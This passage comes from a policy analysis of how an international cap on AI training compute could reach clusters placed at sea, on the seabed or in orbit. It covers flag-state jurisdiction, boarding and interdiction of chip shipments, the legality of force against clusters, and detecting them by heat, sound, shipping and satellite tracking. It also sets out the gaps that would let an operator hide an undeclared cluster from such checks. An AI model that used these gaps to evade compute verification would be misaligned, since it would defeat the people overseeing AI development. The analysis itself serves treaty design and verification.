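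The rules are more contested within another state's economic zone. *Military Activities* reports that some maritime powers think their navies may operate there essentially as they do on the high seas, and that some coastal states disagree.

Article 88 would therefore not prohibit an AI cluster on the high seas, even a military one. Immunity would also make such a cluster hard to inspect. Article 96 extends immunity to ships that a government uses only for noncommercial service, so a state could keep inspectors from boarding by putting the chips for a training run on a government research ship. The parties to a cap would need to waive this immunity for inspections.

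### The deep seabed

The convention calls the seabed beyond every continental shelf "the Area". The International Seabed Authority regulates activities there, but Article 1 defines these activities as only exploring for and exploiting resources. Neither the convention's original mining rules nor their 1994 revision gives the Authority power over a data center that only rests on the seabed.

A cluster on the deep seabed would therefore need no permit from the Authority, though its operator would have to show due regard for mining. The Seabed Treaty's ban, which starts 12 miles from the coast, would not apply either, because it covers only weapons. The cluster would have no flag state because it would not be on a ship, so a cap would have to rely on jurisdiction over the owner or on the state that authorized the project. Such a cluster is unlikely for now, since underwater data centers have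 stayed in shallow coastal water and the deep ocean floor is typically thousands of meters down.

### What the biodiversity agreement requires

The 2023 agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, in force since January 2026, is the closest thing to a planning law for the high seas and the deep seabed. Articles 28 to 32 cover the duty to assess environmental effects, the thresholds and process for assessment, and public notification (Centre for International Law, *2023 BBNJ Agreement*, 2023).

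The duty to assess environmental effects falls on the party with jurisdiction or control over the planned activity. *Use of Marine Biological Diversity of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction*, a guide from the Pacific islands' environmental organization SPREP, sets out two thresholds. The party must screen an activity that may have "more than a minor or transitory effect" on the marine environment, or whose effects are unknown or poorly understood. It must carry out a full assessment, with public notice and consultation, if the activity may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes. According to OceanExpert, the party must also consider cumulative effects and effects on waters under national jurisdiction.

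The 50 MW cluster would probably need environmental screening, since nobody has run one like it in the open ocean. Its main discharge would be heat. Chin and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW data center releases 85 to 90 MW into its cooling water, so this one would release about 43 to 45 MW. The law of the sea counts energy as pollution if it causes harm, but Chin and colleagues consider the heat negligible in open water at present scales, so the cluster might not need a full assessment.

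Even if the assessment found serious risks, the responsible party would decide whether the project could proceed, and other states could not veto it. The assessment would examine damage to the ocean, not the danger of the model being trained. The main benefit for a cap on computing would be the public notice, which could reveal a large cluster before it started work. But these rules would not apply to clusters under a non-party's jurisdiction, or to warships and ships on noncommercial government service, which the agreement exempts.

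### The rules the United States accepts

The United States stayed out of the law of the sea convention mainly because it objected to the original rules on seabed mining. In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced that the country would still follow the convention's balance between states' interests in traditional uses of the sea, such as navigation and overflight. It would also recognize other states' rights in the waters off their coasts if those states respected the rights of the United States and others there.

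President Reagan proclaimed an American exclusive economic zone of 200 nautical miles in 1983. The proclamation claims jurisdiction over artificial islands and over "installations and structures having economic purposes", so the dispute about Article 60 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also arises off American coasts. The United States has claimed a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles since 1988. It is also a party to the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which already gave flag states exclusive jurisdiction over their ships on the high seas and required a genuine link between ship and state.

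The 50 MW cluster's legal position would therefore be much the same off California as off China. The main difference is that the United States has not accepted the convention's compulsory procedures for settling disputes. It also has not ratified the biodiversity agreement, which therefore would not require it to screen an American cluster on the high seas.

### Whether a cap would reach the cluster

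The conclusions below are inferences from the convention. They assume that a cap requires each party to control clusters within its jurisdiction, as the MIRI draft does.

| Zone and type of cluster | Responsible state | Would a cap binding that state reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea (5 miles), moored or fixed | Coastal state | Yes |
| Exclusive economic zone (100 miles), commercial installation | Coastal state | Almost certainly |
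| Exclusive economic zone (100 miles), foreign military installation | Disputed between the coastal state and the operating state | Yes if both have joined, otherwise uncertain |
| Exclusive economic zone (100 miles), ship under way | Flag state, and the coastal state for any power it makes from wind or waves | Yes through the flag state, but only indirectly through the coastal state |
| Extended continental shelf (250 miles), commercial installation on the seabed | Coastal state | Almost certainly |
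| High seas (250 or 1,000 miles), ship with a flag | Flag state | Yes, but enforcement may be weak |
| High seas (250 or 1,000 miles), stateless ship | No flag state, but the owners' home states can regulate them | Only through the owners |
| High seas or deep seabed (1,000 miles), installation | Not assigned, but probably the state that built or authorized it | Probably, though the cap should say so expressly |

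## Stopping chip shipments and facilities on the high seas

A cap on AI training would oblige each flag state to control the clusters on its own ships. Other states would still need a way to act if a flag state did nothing, or if chips were being shipped to an undeclared cluster. Interdiction means stopping, boarding and searching a ship, and seizing cargo where the law allows. On the high seas, a navy normally needs the flag state's permission for any of this.

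### The right of visit

Article 110 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship board a foreign ship without permission if it has reasonable grounds to suspect one of five things:

- The ship is engaged in piracy.
- It is engaged in the slave trade.
- It is making unauthorized broadcasts, and the warship's state has jurisdiction over them.
- It has no nationality.
- It has the same nationality as the warship but flies a foreign flag or refuses to show its own.

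The warship may send an officer in a boat to check the ship's documents. If suspicion remains, the team may examine the ship further. If the suspicions are unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify them, it must receive compensation for any loss. Warships and ships on noncommercial government service are immune.

None of these grounds covers dangerous cargo, so a properly registered freighter carrying 100,000 AI chips has the same protection from boarding as one carrying grain.

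The rule on broadcasting is the closest to what a cap would need. Article 109 covers broadcasts from installations as well as ships, and lets states with jurisdiction "seize the broadcasting apparatus". Negotiators could write a similar rule for computing equipment without amending the convention, because Article 110 allows boarding under "powers conferred by treaty". The new power would apply only to ships of states that had accepted it.

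### The So San and the BBC China

In December 2002, a Spanish warship acting on a tip from American intelligence stopped the So San, a North Korean ship bound for Yemen. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) explains that the boarding was legal because North Korea's register listed no ship of that name. The Spanish found 15 Scud-type missiles and 15 warheads hidden on board. Yemen claimed the missiles, and neither Spain nor the United States had a legal basis for seizing them, so the ship continued its voyage.

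In October 2003, the German-owned ship BBC China was carrying uranium-enrichment centrifuge parts to Libya. The United States reportedly asked the shipping company to divert the ship to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials searched it and stopped the shipment. Because the company cooperated, nobody had to board the ship on the high seas. A ship in port is subject to the port state's laws, which can allow officials to seize cargo as well as inspect it.

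### How states have widened the rule

President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003, partly in response to the So San incident. Participants pledge to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, their delivery systems and related materials. The initiative is not binding and creates no new right to board ships. Participants promise only to "seriously consider" letting others search their ships. By June 2018, 105 countries had joined, but China had not.

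American officials credited the initiative with helping to stop more than 30 shipments by July 2006. The Congressional Research Service cautions that these shipments might have been stopped anyway. Some officials also counted the interception of the ship BBC China as a success for the initiative, although others say it was part of a separate operation.

The United States also signed boarding agreements with 11 flag states between 2004 and 2010, including Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands. The U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* (2004) shows how they work. An American crew that meets a suspect Marshall Islands ship outside any state's territorial sea asks the Marshall Islands to confirm the ship's nationality and authorize a search. The Marshall Islands may agree, search the ship itself, join the search or refuse.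 If it doesn't answer within four hours of acknowledging the request, the Americans may board and search. The Congressional Research Service says the typical deadline in such agreements is two hours.

If the Marshall Islands does not answer the request within four hours, the Americans may search the ship, but they need express authorization to detain it. The Marshall Islands has the first right to seize the cargo and prosecute, although it can waive that right. The four hours start only when the Marshall Islands acknowledges the request. It must do so immediately, but an official could arguably keep the period from starting by ignoring the message.

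The U.S. Department of State's *U.S., Marshall Islands Sign Non-Proliferation Shipboarding Agreement* (2004) claimed that more than half of the world's commercial fleet was now subject to such boarding procedures. The United States has less power over those ships than this figure suggests, because a flag state can still refuse a boarding request if it answers in time.

The 2005 protocol to the convention on unlawful acts at sea extended this approach to a treaty open to many states. Parties must make it a crime to transport weapons of mass destruction and materials for them, and may board each other's ships with the flag state's consent. A party can declare in advance that it will be taken to consent if it doesn't answer a boarding request within four hours.

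The UN Security Council can go further because its decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter bind every state. Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires all states to control materials for weapons of mass destruction, but China had the word "interdict" removed from the draft. Resolution 1874 of 2009, on North Korea, still requires the flag state's consent for inspections on the high seas, but a flag state that refuses must send the ship to a port for inspection.

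The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 largely removes the need to get a flag state's consent for each boarding. In waters that a regional fisheries organization manages, the organization's members may board fishing vessels from any state that has joined the agreement. If inspectors find a serious violation and the flag state fails to act, they may stay on board and have the vessel brought to port.

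| Instrument | Who consents | Deadline | What it covers | What may be seized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 110 | Nobody | None | Five grounds, none about dangerous cargo | Pirate ships and broadcasting equipment; disputed for stateless ships |
| Proliferation Security Initiative | Flag state | None | Weapons of mass destruction, delivery systems, related materials | Whatever existing law allows |
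| US agreement with the Marshall Islands | Flag state, or its silence | 4 hours | The same | Ship and cargo, if the flag state agrees |
| 2005 protocol | Flag state, or its silence if it has opted in | 4 hours for states that opt in | Weapons of mass destruction and materials for them | Whatever the flag state authorizes |
| Resolution 1874 | Flag state, but refusal sends the ship to port | None | Weapons and other goods banned for North Korea | Banned cargo |
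| Fish Stocks Agreement | Flag state, once, by joining | 3 working days to respond to a suspected violation | Fishing rules | Evidence, and the vessel may have to go to port |

### The tanker seizures of 2025 and 2026

Western navies have recently often used Article 110 against the "shadow fleet", the aging tankers of unclear ownership that carry Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil despite sanctions. Many of these ships fly false flags or none, so navies can board them as stateless vessels.

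European navies have often released the tankers they boarded. France stopped the Boracay in September 2025 and let it go within a week, although prosecutors summoned its captain to court (Hirado.hu's *Szabadon engedték a francia hatóságok a feltartóztatott orosz tankerhajót*, 2025). On November 13, 2026, an EU force confirmed that the Midag was using a false flag and then let it continue (The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker*, 2026). Spanish commandos boarded the Soufia 1 off Oman on December 1 and found it had no flag, but it also sailed on (The Straits Times' *EU naval force boards vessel in Indian Ocean*).

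Britain detained the tanker Smyrtos in June 2026, but had boarded it in British territorial waters. *Russia's Shadow Fleet Meets British Enforcement* (Morgan, 2026) reports that Cameroon had removed the ship and about 35 others from its register earlier that month, after European diplomatic pressure. Parties to a cap could put similar pressure on registries that accept undeclared clusters.

The United States has gone further. On December 10, 2025, its Coast Guard seized the tanker Skipper in international waters under a US court warrant. The Maritime Executive's *Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Gets Under Way in U.S. Coast Guard Custody* (2025) estimates that its oil was worth more than $90 million. On January 7, 2026, American forces seized the Bella 1, by then renamed Marinera, after chasing it for more than two weeks. The National Maritime Foundation, an Indian research institute, records that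 the tanker had switched from a false Guyanese flag to a Russian one during the chase.

Lawyers disagree more about whether a state may keep a stateless ship than about whether it may board one. According to Just Security, an American law journal, Article 110 was probably the basis for boarding the Skipper, but continuing to exercise jurisdiction over the ship is more contentious. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes one theory under which any state may exercise jurisdiction over a stateless ship, and another under which the state needs a connection to the ship, such as the nationality of its crew or owner.

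The convention's wording favors requiring a state to have some connection to a stateless ship before seizing it. The convention expressly lets states seize pirate ships and illegal broadcasting equipment, but for stateless ships it provides only for checking documents and examining the ship. Supporters of the broader theory can reply that seizing a stateless ship violates no flag state's rights.

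The Marinera case is harder for the United States to defend because the ship was flying a Russian flag when American forces seized it. If the new registration was valid, Article 110 no longer applied. The United States could answer that the convention generally forbids changing flags during a voyage. A court may never decide the question. CNA's *The Shadow Fleet's New Flags Challenge Order at Sea* (2026) predicts that the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea would find that it lacked jurisdiction over the United States, which has not ratified the convention.

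Owners can avoid boarding under Article 110 by registering their ships properly. McGill International Review's *Why Russia’s Shadow Fleet Is Harder To Stop Than It Looks* cites a Ukrainian intelligence report that Russia is preparing to put 80 tankers under its own flag. The owner of an AI cluster at sea could likewise register it with any willing state that hasn't joined a cap on AI computing, and other navies would then have no grounds to board it under that article.

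### A freighter full of AI chips

Suppose an American Coast Guard ship meets a Marshall Islands freighter carrying 1,000 H100s to an undeclared floating cluster in the Pacific. The freighter's papers are in order, so Article 110 does not apply.

The American agreement with the Marshall Islands does not help either. It defines weapons of mass destruction as nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, which leaves no room to argue that AI is a new kind. Chips could count as "related materials" only if they were "destined for use" in making, using or delivering such weapons, as chips bound for a laboratory that simulates warheads might be. The Marshall Islands could still permit a search, as any flag state can, but it would have no deadline and no duty to cooperate.

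The 2005 protocol, resolution 1874 and the Fish Stocks Agreement do not cover a commercial shipment of chips either. Parties to a cap would therefore need a boarding agreement of their own, with at least these additions:

- **Chips as cargo:** The agreement should cover any unapproved shipment above a set quantity, such as the MIRI draft agreement's 16 H100-equivalents. It should apply whatever the chips' intended use.
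- **Advance consent:** Flag states could consent when they join, as they do for fisheries, or accept a deadline that starts when the request is sent.
- **Power to hold the chips:** Without it, inspectors could find a banned shipment and have to let it go, as the Spanish did with the So San.
- **Chips that belong to the vessel:** The Marshall Islands agreement covers transporting goods to or from someone. A Panthalassa vessel uses its chips itself, so the new agreement should cover operating a cluster as well as delivering one.
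- **Government ships:** Any waiver of immunity for inspections should also cover boardings, or a state could move chips on a naval supply ship.

China's position would matter a great deal because the MIRI draft relies on China and the United States to lead enforcement. China has stayed out of the Proliferation Security Initiative and objected to the word "interdict", which suggests that it would be reluctant to accept boardings. The Arms Control Association reported in 2004 that Russia and China doubted whether intercepting cargo in transit was legal or practical. China might be more willing to accept boardings under an agreement that gave it equal control, but that is speculation.

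Even a good agreement would not cover a freighter flying the flag of a state that had not joined it. That state could permit a search, or the Security Council could require one.

### Why ports and factories are better places to stop chips

Searching a ship for chips is difficult even with permission. A standard server holds eight H100s, so two servers reach the limit of 16. A shipment of 1,000 H100s would take 125 servers, which would fit in a few shipping containers, and a large ship carries thousands of containers. A boarding party would need a tip about which container to open, and at sea it could not easily reach one at the bottom of a stack.

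Cargo is easier to inspect in port than at sea, because officials have cranes, more time and the authority of their own country's law. A cap could require each party to make unapproved chip exports illegal, so that customs officers could seize the chips without asking the flag state for permission. But chips are light and valuable enough to travel by air, so they might pass through only one port, the last before the cluster. If that port were in a non-party state, the parties' customs officers might never see the chips.

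Control at the factory would catch chips earlier. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them. That concentration makes it feasible to track new chips, as the MIRI draft requires. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that diverting chips in transit becomes easier as the number needed for a violation falls, but they do not expect tracking to fail at any particular cluster size.

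Factory controls cannot stop chips that were sold before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, a research institute, suggesting that hundreds of thousands to millions of existing chips have no known owner. Interdiction at sea would be most useful against these chips, and as a backup when controls at ports or factories fail to stop new ones.

### Force against a cluster already in place

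The options for stopping a cluster already running on the high seas depend partly on its legal form. Acting against an installation is harder to justify legally than acting against a stateless ship, because Article 110 refers to ships and the convention's exception for installations covers only broadcasting.

Article 111 of the convention also allows hot pursuit. If a self-steering cluster broke a coastal state's rules in its exclusive economic zone and fled, the state could chase it onto the high seas and arrest it. The state must first give a signal that the ship can see or hear, then begin the chase inside the zone and continue it without interruption. The convention does not specify how to signal to a vessel with no crew.

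The MIRI draft agreement goes much further. Its Article XII lets any party take Protective Actions if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These include seizing clusters and launching cyberattacks or military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues want sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council to come first, except in emergencies. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must publicly explain its target and the conditions for stopping.

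A party doesn't need the Executive Council's approval before it attacks. The Council reviews the attack afterward, but the United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself. It is also unclear which violations justify force. A company that slightly exceeded the FLOP limit to train a translation model would break Article IV, but it could deny that the run was "aimed at" superintelligence.

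The UN Charter is stricter. Article 2 forbids the use of force against another state, with two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorize force under Chapter VII, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". States may also consent to force on their own territory or ships. Under Article 103, the Charter prevails over any conflicting treaty, so the MIRI draft cannot create a new exception.

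Scher and colleagues rely on self-defense, arguing that superintelligence would threaten everyone so quickly that states may have to act first. Their argument is hard to reconcile with Article 51, because training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments and lawyers accept self-defense against an imminent attack, but nobody knows whether a particular training run would produce a superintelligence, let alone one that attacked. The argument would be stronger if a state had announced that it would use the model as a weapon.

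Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These cases show that states use force to stop weapons programs, but not that the UN Charter allows it. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor as a clear violation of the Charter.

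In 1987 and 1988, the United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf, claiming self-defense after attacks on ships. The International Court of Justice held in 2003 that the strikes did not qualify as self-defense. A state that destroyed an AI cluster would have an even weaker claim if the cluster's owner had attacked nobody.

Parties to the draft could consent in advance to Protective Actions against their own clusters, and they promise not to retaliate against proper ones. Non-parties make no such promise, and the safest legal route for acting against a non-party's cluster would be a Security Council resolution, which would need the United States and China to support it and Russia, Britain and France not to veto it.

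### Why nobody can board a satellite

The Outer Space Treaty has no equivalent of the right of visit, even for an unregistered satellite. It also applies the UN Charter in space, so the limits on force are the same as at sea. The MIRI draft's Protective Actions could extend to orbit, although the draft describes superintelligence as a threat "anywhere on earth".

Boarding satellites would also be impractical. Robotic spacecraft have docked with satellites to keep them working longer, but with the owners' cooperation. A state could in theory send one to grab an AI satellite and push it out of orbit, but the owner might treat the approach as an attack. Doing this to thousands of satellites would take an enormous fleet.

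Missiles can destroy satellites, but the debris endangers other satellites. When Russia shot down one of its own satellites in 2021, it created more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. Jamming a satellite's radio links would do less damage, but a training run could continue if its data were already on board. To retrieve the model, the operator would have to wait for the jamming to stop or send the model to another satellite by laser.

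A cyberattack might stop the run without creating debris, if the attacker could get into the system. Otherwise, the easiest targets are the operator's control stations on the ground. But bombing a control station is an attack on the territory of the state that hosts it, just as bombing a data center there would be.

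## Detecting large computing facilities from a distance

Someone has to find an undeclared cluster before anyone can board, inspect or shut it down. Remote sensors work well for detecting objects in orbit and identifying their owners, but poorly for doing so on the deep seabed. They cannot establish whether a cluster in either place is training a model.

### The two rules of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means, to check compliance with two agreements they signed on May 26, 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defenses against missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles.

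Neither agreement allowed inspections. Perry (1977), in *The Faces of Verification*, recounts that the United States had demanded inspections in arms talks since 1946, while the Soviet Union usually called them an excuse for espionage. By July 1968, American officials were privately ready to do without them. According to *Arms control and satellites* in The Space Review, they trusted their satellite photographs enough that a 1968 intelligence report said the Soviet Union had started no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year.

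Article XII of the ABM Treaty protected checking from a distance by forbidding each party to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification or to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". Article V of the Interim Agreement contained the same two rules.

The rules worked because both countries wanted to protect their satellites, and because the agreements limited things satellites could count, such as missile silos and large radars, which take a long time to build and don't move. The ABM Treaty also set up a joint commission to discuss ambiguous cases, including unintended interference with sensors.

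The ban on concealment had an exception for "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". Perry reports that American officials later thought the Soviet Union had taken unfair advantage of this exception. The United States had foreseen the problem, and six days before the signing its delegation stressed that the ban mattered for places where submarines were fitted out or berthed, since a roof over a dock would hide them.

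The MIRI draft agreement already contains versions of both rules. If negotiators also copied the exception, a company that now seals servers in underwater vessels could claim to be exempt because this is its current practice. A safer rule would require every submerged cluster to be declared.

The ABM Treaty protects sensors only if a state uses them in line with international law. A similar clause in an AI agreement would protect satellites, and presumably underwater microphones on the high seas, but not microphones planted secretly in another country's territorial sea.

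Perry also identifies a political limit. To stop a violation, a government usually has to reveal what it knows, which may expose how its sensors work. It might therefore keep quiet about a cluster it had found.

### Heat and sound from a cluster on the seabed

Teague and colleagues examined whether outsiders could find an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents drawing 150 to 200 MW. They assumed 75 to 100 pods of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed about 35 meters down. No independently verified underwater pod reaches 2 MW, but today's commercial pods operate at about that depth.

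Nearly all the electricity a cluster uses turns into heat, which the current carries away. The faster the water moves, the less each cubic meter warms up:

Temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing)

Teague and colleagues assume that a seabed computing cluster 100 meters wide releases 200 MW of heat, which mixes through 10 meters of water. Warming a cubic meter of seawater by one degree Celsius takes about 4 million joules, so water flowing past the cluster at 0.17 meters per second would warm by 0.3°C. Sea surface temperatures vary naturally by 0.3 to 0.5°C even in the steadier ocean basins, so a satellite could not distinguish this warming from natural variation. Coastal currents are usually faster, which spreads the heat through more water, and the heat also has to rise from the seabed before a satellite can measure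 it. Teague and colleagues therefore consider heat detection unlikely along most open coasts.

A verifier could use thermal images to check calm waters for large clusters. By the same formula, in a lake or sheltered inlet where the water moves at 0.005 meters per second, a 150 MW cluster 300 meters wide would warm the water by about 0.7°C, or by 2.4°C if the heat mixed through only 10 meters of depth. Averaging many images of one spot might also reveal a weaker but persistent warm patch, although clouds would limit the number of usable images.

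Current satellites are not well suited to the task. Landsat-8's thermal images have a resolution of 100 meters, about the width of the densest cluster in the study. The newer HotSat-2 can resolve 3.5 meters, but it lacks the paired infrared channels needed to measure sea temperature accurately. Researchers tracked the warm plume of a South Korean nuclear plant for 100 kilometers, but the plant had a capacity of about 5,900 MW and released its warm water at the surface from a single point.

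Sound carries farther through water than heat does. Electrical transformers hum at twice the frequency of their power supply, at 100 or 120 hertz. Teague and colleagues estimate that the whole cluster produces 127 to 147 decibels, measured one meter away, compared with 156 for an offshore wind turbine. A sensor needs about 75 decibels to pick out the hum, so the sound can fade by 52 to 72 decibels and still be detected. In shallow water it fades by about 15 decibels with each tenfold increase in distance, which gives a detection range of 3 to 60 kilometers.

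The paper narrows the detection range to roughly 5 to 20 kilometers because contact with the seabed weakens sound further over long distances. Its noise estimate could be off by 15 decibels in either direction, which by its formula would change the range by a factor of ten.

A territorial sea extends 22 kilometers from shore, so a sensor would usually have to be inside it to detect the sound of a cluster near the coast. The US Navy's long-range listening network would be little help because it depends on a layer of water, roughly 600 to 1,200 meters down at middle latitudes, that carries sound for hundreds of kilometers. Today's pods are in water far too shallow for their sound to reach that layer.

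Hearing a hum would not identify its source, because ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations produce the same tone. A stationary source where nobody has declared an installation would be more suspicious. To confirm what it was, verifiers could send a small underwater drone with side-scan sonar, which makes a picture of the seabed from echoes. A few passes would cover 9 hectares, but verifiers would first need to know roughly where to send the drone.

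Teague and colleagues conclude that an agreement would have to expressly permit such sensors and surveys. A state that refused to allow microphones or regular drone surveys in its waters would attract suspicion, though its reason might be to protect its submarines.

### Why construction and servicing are easier to see

An underwater cluster has to be built on land and carried out to sea. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and the same kind of shipyard makes large pressure vessels. Teague and colleagues assume that 20 to 30 yards worldwide could make the pods for an underwater cluster. Analysts already use satellite images of shipyards to estimate how many warships they produce, and could also look for unusual numbers of steel cylinders.

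The cable is another clue, because the ships that lay it can be tracked. About 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that a large cluster needs. These ships carry transponders for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts a ship's identity and position by radio, and satellites can receive the signal far from land.

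A crew can switch off its ship's AIS transponder or send false data, but it cannot hide the ship from radar satellites, which work at night and through clouds. Analysts compare the radar images with the AIS signals and look for ships that appear only on radar. They already use this method to enforce sanctions and fishing rules.

Servicing would create more traffic, because repair ships would probably have to keep returning to the same spot unless the operator had installed many spare chips and links. Teague and colleagues think a cluster could in principle stay hidden throughout, but that satellites would much more likely reveal it during construction or maintenance if someone were actively watching the yards and cable ships.

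This method could miss a cable that a state laid before the agreement took effect, or one that looked like an ordinary wind farm connection. Old satellite images and AIS ship-tracking records could help investigators reconstruct what happened. The method would also be harder to apply if companies began to mass-produce pods, because the number of suitable shipyards may grow.

Floating platforms are much easier to find because optical and radar satellites can image them while they are operating. A floating cluster may also release warm water near the surface, where thermal sensors work best. Satellites observe busy coasts more often than the middle of the ocean, so verifiers would have to request images of remote areas. A cap could make monitoring easier by requiring every floating cluster to broadcast its position continuously. Verifiers would then have reason to send a ship if a known cluster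 stopped transmitting.

### What a data center in orbit gives away

A satellite can't use water or air to carry its heat away, so it needs large radiators. The heat that a surface radiates depends on its temperature and on its emissivity, which measures how well it radiates compared with a perfect emitter. For a flat panel at 300 kelvin (27°C) with an emissivity of 0.9, radiating from both sides, the calculation is:

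2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10^-8 × 300^4 ≈ 830 watts per square meter

Radiating 1 MW of heat takes about 1,200 square meters of panel. The panel also absorbs heat from the Sun and the Earth, which Forethought estimates at 137 watts per square meter. This would raise the area to about 1,450 square meters, though the exact figure depends on the panel's coating and its angle to the Sun.

Hotter radiators can be smaller. In Forethought's model, which uses slightly better paint, a panel sheds 633 watts per square meter at 20°C and 866 at 40°C, net of the heat it absorbs. But chips slow down at around 83 to 85°C, which limits the coolant to perhaps 40 to 60°C.

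The solar panels would be larger than the radiators. According to Forethought, SpaceX's Starlink V3 satellites get 50.4 kilowatts from 257 square meters of panels. At that rate, 1 MW takes about 5,100 square meters, or 7,700 if the operator allows for five years of wear. In orbit, the 150 to 200 MW cluster that Teague and colleagues imagined on the seabed would need 18 to 24 hectares of radiators, before allowing for absorbed heat, and at least 76 to 102 hectares of solar panels. The operator could divide the radiators and panels among many satellites but would still need them.

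Launching a computing cluster into orbit would also be conspicuous. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust within minutes, and governments normally warn pilots and sailors away from areas where rocket stages may fall. In Forethought's slow scenario, about 1,095 Starship launches carry 4,000 MW of computing. At that ratio, a cluster of 150 to 200 MW would take roughly 40 to 55 launches.

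After a launch, radars and telescopes measure each new object's position several times. Analysts use these measurements to calculate the object's orbit, then match the object to the launch and give it a catalog number. The US military publishes a catalog of these objects, although it leaves out the orbits of some secret American satellites. Its radars can track objects about 10 centimeters across in low orbits, so they could easily track a single Starmind satellite, which would need more than 200 square meters of radiators to shed the heat from its 175 kilowatts of power.

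The catalog also helps establish whose satellite it is. Trackers can trace an object back to its launch, so they usually know which state's rocket carried it, even if no state has registered it. Finding the operator can take longer when one rocket releases dozens of small satellites, and tracking won't reveal a later sale or who is renting the chips. Investigators can look for that information in records and question the launch company.

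A satellite's size and heat set a rough limit on how much computing it can do. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, a 1 MW satellite could run about 500 to 670 H100s. Radar images or photographs taken from another satellite could show the size of its panels, and an infrared sensor could in principle measure the temperature of its radiators. If the chips used half as much power, the radiators would cool from 27°C to about -21°C, ignoring absorbed heat, unless the operator shut off some of them. A verifier might therefore be able to tell whether the chips were in heavy use.

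The limit becomes less useful as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a satellite built five years later with the same panels could do roughly ten times as much computing.

### Who owns it, and is it training?

The table combines these findings. The entries for floating and orbital clusters are inferences from how the sensors work.

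| Location | Is something there? | Whose is it? | Is it training a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep seabed | Hard to tell once it is running | Hard to tell without tracing the ships that built it | Unknown |
| Shallow seabed near a coast | More likely to be noticed during construction and servicing | The coastal state is the first suspect, especially if a cable leads ashore | Unknown |
| Floating platform | Visible if someone looks | Usually known from its transponder or flag, unless these are false | Unknown |
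| Orbit | Yes | Launching state almost always known, operator usually | Unknown |

Computing facilities on the deep seabed would be hard to detect because several methods fail there at once. Light doesn't reach the seabed, heat disperses long before it gets to the surface, and most of the ocean floor has never been surveyed in detail. Sound might carry further in deep water than near the coast, but it would not reveal who owned a facility. Even well-documented events under water can be hard to attribute. Denmark, Germany and Sweden jointly confirmed that deliberate explosions had damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022, but it proved difficult to establish who was responsible. Governments also never agreed on who caused the Vela flash of 1979.

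Small clusters are harder to find in most places. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centers on land above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They add that Epoch AI used public records and satellite images to identify facilities holding only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it was looking only for large sites. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's cap in 12 days and would draw only 1.5 to 2 MW. Under water, it would fit into one of the pods that Teague and colleagues assume and release about one hundredth as much heat as their full cluster. In orbit, it would still need around 2,000 square meters of radiators. A lower cap would therefore make detection much harder on land and under water, but not in orbit.

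In orbit, the difficulty is instead telling an AI cluster from an ordinary satellite. A Starlink V3 satellite's 50.4 kilowatts could power 25 to 33 H100s, more than the 16 allowed outside declared facilities. A verifier who saw only the solar panels could not rule out a covered chip cluster on any satellite of that size.

American officials faced a similar difficulty in 1969, when they considered banning tests of missiles with several warheads. Such missiles release several objects in space, as did American spy satellites, which dropped their film to Earth in capsules. Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, reported that weight, propulsion, and the time and place of release were not distinctive enough to tell the two apart. According to The Space Review, the office also worried that negotiators expected too much of its satellites.

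Training is even harder to recognize from outside, since it can run on the same chips as a chatbot. Radiators that stay hot for weeks could come from a long training run or a popular chatbot. Scher and Thiergart doubt that even direct measurements of a chip's power use would reliably show what a determined state was doing with the chip, and a distant sensor would provide less information than those measurements.

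More than 80 percent of data center power in 2024 went to work other than AI, so a search for data centers would mostly find ones used for something else. A few thousand chips are also easy to hide once a state has them, since a cluster of 5,000 H100s uses about as much power as 5,500 American homes. One recommendation is therefore to track the chips themselves from the factory onward, alongside the search for data centers.

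## Checking what an unreachable cluster is computing

Whether a computing cluster breaks a training cap depends on what it runs, whereas a missile on the seabed breaks the Seabed Treaty by its presence alone. Scher and Thiergart point out that training a model and answering queries use the same basic arithmetic, so a verifier has to look for indirect signs of which one the cluster is doing.

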